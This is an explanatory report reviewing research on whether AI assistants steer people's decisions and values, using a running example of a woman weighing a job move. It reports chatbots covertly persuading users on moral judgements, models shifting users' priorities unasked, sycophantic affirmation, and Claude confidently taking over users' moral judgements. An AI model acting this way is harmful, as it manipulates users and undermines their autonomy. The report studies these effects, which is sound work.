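The Spotify row compares listeners with one another, while the Columbia rows measure how unpopular the chosen items were, but the pattern is consistent. A system tends to choose popular items when it has no personal information. Adding that information makes people's choices differ more from one another but gives each person less variety. Matz and colleagues also found that people with unusual tastes generally didn't receive more unusual selections from their personalised agents. An agent can therefore make people look more individual without reflecting how they actually differ.

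Participants in the Columbia studies didn't experience the consequences of the agents' choices, so the studies can't show whether tastes changed. People kept their own habits when they made the final selection. Their choices were about as unusual and varied when ChatGPT only sorted the catalogue as when the order was random, apart from one small difference. Delegating the choice to an agent changed the selections far more than ranking did.

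### One lean for everyone

In the farm experiment, coin flips balanced the agents' preferences, but when many people consult the same model, even a weak lean can shift many decisions in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 human career advisers have equal numbers of clients, and each makes clients five percentage points more likely to choose either career or family, with the direction set at random. These leans largely cancel out, leaving an average lean of around 5/√10,000, or 0.05 points. Among 100,000 clients, that changes the balance by about 50 decisions. If all the clients instead consult one model that leans five points towards career, the balance changes by 5,000 decisions.

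Real advisers share fashions and prejudices, so their biases would cancel out less completely. People can also use different models, and a recommender's ranking rule can push many users in one direction too, as the experiment on X suggests. But an assistant can push many clients in one direction without learning anything about Hanna, and neither she nor any other client could notice it from their own decisions.

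AI shopping agents already favour some products and page positions over others. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose from eight products in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. The models never chose some brands of stapler. All three also favoured products in the top row, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

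A software update could change these preferences suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's purchases shifted substantially between products, and it switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers had also told these agents that the buyer had no particular requirements, and precise requirements might reduce such preferences, as they did in the flight experiments.

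### What outsiders can check

Researchers can study a feed by comparing the posts it shows people with others it could have shown them, as they did on X. Assistants are harder to audit because they write a new reply each time, and no public catalogue lists the plans they left out. A researcher's test account also lacks the memories and connected apps that may influence the advice Hanna gets.

Outsiders can still test the model, as Allouah and colleagues did. To find out whether it recommends a move more often to single people than to married ones, a researcher could submit each version of the same question 39,200 times, enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. This would show whether the advice differs, but not how many people follow it.

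Researchers can obtain real conversations by asking users to donate them. Matz and colleagues paid participants to upload at least four weeks of their ChatGPT history. They kept only the users' messages, but other researchers could ask to keep the replies too. People willing to share their private chats may differ from those who aren't. A few hundred histories are also far too few to detect a one-point effect on decisions.

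Providers have better tools. Han and colleagues used a model to score replies to a fixed set of prompts from ten versions of Meta's chatbot, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts in live tests. Meta could therefore estimate users' reactions before releasing a new version. A provider could try to predict influence in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to estimate how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They used it to select persuasive replies, but a provider could use a similar model to flag them. Han and colleagues caution that slow outcomes, such as whether users keep coming back, are much harder to predict.

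To measure effects that take months to appear, an assistant's provider could adopt another of Spotify's practices, which is to keep some randomly selected users out of its home-page tests for long periods. The provider could give a similar group advice that always makes the case for each option, then compare their later decisions with those of other users. It would need users' consent to ask about those decisions, and outside researchers would need access to the results to check the provider's conclusions.

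## Whether conversations with AI change what people value

A provider that followed its users for months could ask what they care about as well as what they decided. Most experiments on assistants have measured only choices, and the experiments on feeds measured mainly opinions. But in 2026, researchers measured people's moral judgements and value priorities before and after they talked with a model. This evidence applies directly to assistants, so there is less need to infer their effects from studies of recommenders.

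### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, one chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the rating. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

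If a participant's first rating was above five, the researchers instructed the chatbot to make the participant more lenient. If it was below five, the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and if it was exactly five, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Participants did not know about these instructions. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them rated the same acts again.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
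|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings were still at their new level two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over time, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the influence, though they don't report asking participants whether they had noticed it.

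The rule for choosing a direction always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own when people answer a second time. Participants had 13 seconds for each rating, so someone who hastily chose 8 might well have chosen 7 on another try. This drift might not show in the average for the unrelated conversations, because high first ratings would fall while low ones would rise. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Choosing the direction by coin flip, as in the experiment with the analysts, would have avoided the problem.

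Participants could also change their verdict on one manager without changing what they value. For example, a participant could become more lenient because the chatbot suggested that the relative deserved a second chance, while caring about fairness as much as before. Participants did not significantly change how much punishment they thought the person deserved when the chatbot argued for leniency, which suggests that the change was narrow.

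Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that a few minutes with a chatbot can affect moral judgements for weeks. It comes from a small group of mostly students who talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them.

### A thinking partner forbidden to recommend

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) removed those instructions in a September experiment, reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for three people whose real dilemmas came from an online forum. In one dilemma, which closely resembles Hanna's, someone must decide whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay with their partner in the city they prefer.

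Everyone advised on the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before writing about the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The instructions named no values.

After each piece of advice, participants read descriptions of people with different goals and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The researchers grouped the answers into four broad values: openness to change (O), which includes independence and new experiences; self-enhancement (E), which includes achievement and power; conservation (C), which includes security and tradition; and self-transcendence (S), which is mainly concern for others. They subtracted each participant's average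 rating, so that the scores showed which values mattered more to that person than others. They then calculated

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5S)/10

Each multiplier is the number of questions about that value. A score of zero means personal and social concerns have equal weight, and a positive score means personal concerns have more.

Personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to people who only read the summary. These increases are about a third to a half of a standard deviation, and most of the rise came from achievement and power. People's ratings of their concern for others hardly fell, but their own advancement became more important to them by comparison.

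By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 and were indistinguishable from zero. About a third of the gap closed because the control group drifted in the direction the other groups had moved earlier, and the rest closed because those groups moved back.

The cause of the change in participants' priorities is uncertain. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra thinking may have contributed. Rahman and colleagues suspect the cause is that the models' outputs reflect the priorities of Western, individualistic cultures, as earlier tests had found. How much participants liked or trusted a model did not predict how much their priorities changed.

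The two experiments differed in what they measured as well as in whether the influence was deliberate, so the difference in intent may not explain why one effect lasted and the other faded. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts again, and people can remember a conclusion they reached about a particular manager. Rahman and colleagues asked new questions about general priorities, after participants had started thinking about someone else's problem.

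### A brief shift and a binding contract

A shift in values that lasts a few minutes matters if someone makes a decision during those minutes. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that the values on a person's mind at the time of a choice best predict what they choose.

In the earlier example with four plans, Hanna came to prefer moving after a year in the new job had raised w, the weight she gives her career, from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose instead that talking through the offer raises w by the same amount, but only for one evening. If she signs the contract that night, she will wake up with her old priorities and a plan that doesn't fit them.

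This can happen only if the decision is close. If Hanna's usual w were 0.3, a rise to 0.4 would still leave her preferring to stay. She would also have to decide quickly and be unable to reverse the decision easily, which is more likely when giving up a flat than when buying a book. Her choice would then be a steered choice, because the change in her priorities would not have lasted beyond it.

Sleeping on the decision should help, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because participants moved on to a new dilemma without being asked to reconsider the previous one. When Hanna returns to her decision the next morning, she may also reopen the conversation, and the same considerations could become prominent again. The researchers also didn't score which option participants recommended, so we don't know whether the change in priorities affected their advice.

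An experiment with real money found no clear effect on decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant acting as an adviser, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The researchers did not tell the model to persuade anyone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

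People planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking with the model, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. The lower figure for the model would fit a shift towards personal concerns, but a further analysis weakly favoured the model having no effect. Compared with no advice, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1, so they don't establish whether the model changed how much people planned to give.

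The model affirmed people's existing plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the entire prize to charity in all 20 trials. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. A model's strong leaning therefore doesn't necessarily influence its users, because the model may adapt to them first. Maier and colleagues found that the model's sycophancy coincided with little change in behaviour.

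### Users who hand over the judgement

Experiments can't show how often people let an assistant decide what matters, because researchers design the situations people are put in. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, which is close to what this report means by "ends". A value judgement is distorted if it no longer reflects the values the person holds.

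Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. After talking with Claude, the person starts to put titles and pay, which they wouldn't normally prioritize, ahead of the creative work they value. Hanna's change would be of the same kind if the assistant led her to put a senior position above her weekends with the children.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone valued before the conversation, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion instead. They had Claude rate how far each user handed moral judgements to the assistant:

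- *Mild*: the user occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say.
- *Moderate*: the user regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- *Severe*: the user systematically leaves moral judgement to it, for example by saying that they trust only its ethical guidance.

Severe potential for value distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate potential in about 1 in 210 and mild potential in about 1 in 70. If the same rates applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 48,000 of those conversations would have severe potential.

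The researchers found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including false beliefs and actions that don't fit a person's values, in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about education and careers. Hanna's question could fall into either group, depending on whether she asks about the contract or about her sister.

Users typically asked Claude to judge whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they accepted the answer without pushing back. Claude sometimes answered confidently, calling the partner toxic or telling the user to leave. Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude went along with it. The chatbot in Hong Kong, by contrast, argued for a particular position.

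These rates measure risk in the transcripts, not how many people's values changed. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, and in the main sample they found none for value judgements. This is weak reassurance, because they could detect distortion only if a user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed might see nothing to regret. The severity ratings are also rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

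Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. The method partly explains this difference, because those signs included expressions of regret, and users who regret something are unlikely to praise it.

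As with flattery, training directly on these ratings could reward a model for taking over its users' judgement. The researchers tested this less directly, using a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They used it to choose among Claude's replies to 360 invented conversations in which users invited the assistant to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement.

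### Advice that people act on

An assistant's influence on what people value may depend less on the conversation than on what they do afterwards. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tracked 2,302 British adults for two to three weeks after a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

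At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed some suggestion from their conversation. The rate for personal advice stayed above 60% even when the researchers' software classed the stakes as highest. Some people may have exaggerated in these self-reports, but there is no sign in the figures that they ignored the model when a decision was important.

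Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies, which the control group did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

Luettgau and colleagues didn't measure whether people's ultimate goals had changed. A person who follows a suggestion to ask for a raise may want exactly what they wanted before. The well-being result is also hard to interpret. If the advice had quickly led many people away from what they cared about, we might expect them to feel worse, and on average they didn't. But two or three weeks is too short to judge the effects of moving to another city, and people can come to want different things without feeling worse.

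The study matters mainly because it shows that people act on AI advice outside the conversation. If behaviour can create preferences, as Franklin and colleagues argue, acting on this advice could change what many users value, even if the conversations themselves changed nobody's priorities for more than a few minutes.

### The result that is still missing

None of these studies shows that an ordinary planning assistant, with no instructions to persuade, lastingly changed what people value. The lasting effect came from a chatbot instructed to persuade people toward a particular target. The effect found without such a target faded by the next task.

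*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which 1,400 American adults were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. As the title indicates, the sycophantic AI affected how people experienced time with others. If Hanna began to find conversations with her sister tiring, she might have less reason to stay nearby, even if she valued her sister as much as before.

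Researchers can detect a lasting change in values. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment without AI in which a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, still had a measurable effect four weeks later. Researchers could similarly ask people about their values before they consult an assistant about a real decision, such as whether to take a new job, and again months afterwards. They would need to compare people who made the same choice with and without the assistant. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the conversation or the new job had changed someone's values.

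### When a change of ends is objectionable

Even clear evidence that conversations with AI change what people value would not show that the change was bad. People also come to want different things when they have children, study a subject or listen to a good friend, and few would want to prevent that.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reject the idea that a system should simply avoid shifting preferences away from some natural baseline. They criticise Carroll and colleagues' penalty, which is based on random recommendations, because it ignores whether the user welcomes the shift. They would ask about the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes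 mushrooms but would like to like them, and so would benefit from a system that changed this taste.

A second test is whether the person consents. If a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask for permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. Hanna's assistant could tell her that a long discussion of her career might lead her to rethink living near her family, and ask whether she wanted that. But nobody can yet predict such effects for an individual.

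Franklin and colleagues argue that even a preference someone is glad to have can come about in an unacceptable way. They draw on the view that subliminal influence violates a person's autonomy because it keeps them from understanding why they want what they want. Learning and deliberately working on one's own character don't have this problem. Ashton and Franklin add that people can be manipulated even when they know about it, so disclosure alone doesn't make a method acceptable.

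Suppose that Hanna ends up putting her career first. The tests give different answers depending on how that happened.

| How it happened | Did she want to change in this way? | Did she agree to it? | Could she see and judge the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asked the assistant to challenge her fear of change, and it argued both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She took the job after balanced advice and came to love the work | She had no view | Only to the move | Mostly |
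| She asked for a salary comparison, and the assistant kept calling her attachment to her family timid | No | No | Hardly |

The salary comparison is objectionable even if Hanna is later delighted with her new life, because she would be judging that life by priorities the assistant gave her. Ashton and Franklin recognise a deeper version of this problem, in which a system could first change a person's meta-preferences and then change the preferences themselves with the person's approval. What Hanna wanted to become before the conversations is therefore better evidence than what she says afterwards.

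Coming to love the work is the harder case. Hanna could not have consented to that change in any detail, because she didn't know what the job would be like. Students starting a degree are in the same position, and requiring informed consent to every change in what people value would rule out most education. In such cases, how the change came about has to matter more. It counts in Hanna's favour that the assistant presented the reasons for staying as well as for leaving, and that she could have come home after the trial period.

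These tests don't clearly cover unintended influence. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences. By that standard, the thinking partners in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did not manipulate anyone, since nobody had told them to favour personal concerns. Yet the participants hadn't asked for the shift and had little chance of noticing it. If a developer learns that its model has such an effect and leaves it in place, it can no longer call the effect accidental.

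An assistant can also fail by holding people to values they would otherwise outgrow. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero modelled this at Google DeepMind in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), where V is a user's values and M is the assistant's record of them. At each step, the assistant's influence changes V by α(M − V), where α is the strength of that influence. The assistant also updates its record, moving M a fraction λ of the way towards V.

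Suppose the children grow up and no longer want Hanna around every weekend, and the weight she gives her career rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Her assistant still has 0.5 on record. With α = 0.2, it lowers the weight by 0.04, to 0.66. With λ = 0.1, its record rises only to 0.52, so it will keep pushing the weight down. An assistant that updated its record fully at each step would soon stop doing this.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that strong, unchanging alignment with a person's past values could stop individuals and whole groups from adapting when their circumstances change. Their model assumes that assistants pull people towards their old values, so it shows the consequences of that influence but not that the influence exists. Still, the warning means that an assistant can't protect Hanna's goals just by preserving them, and would have to ask her from time to time whether its record still describes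 what she wants.
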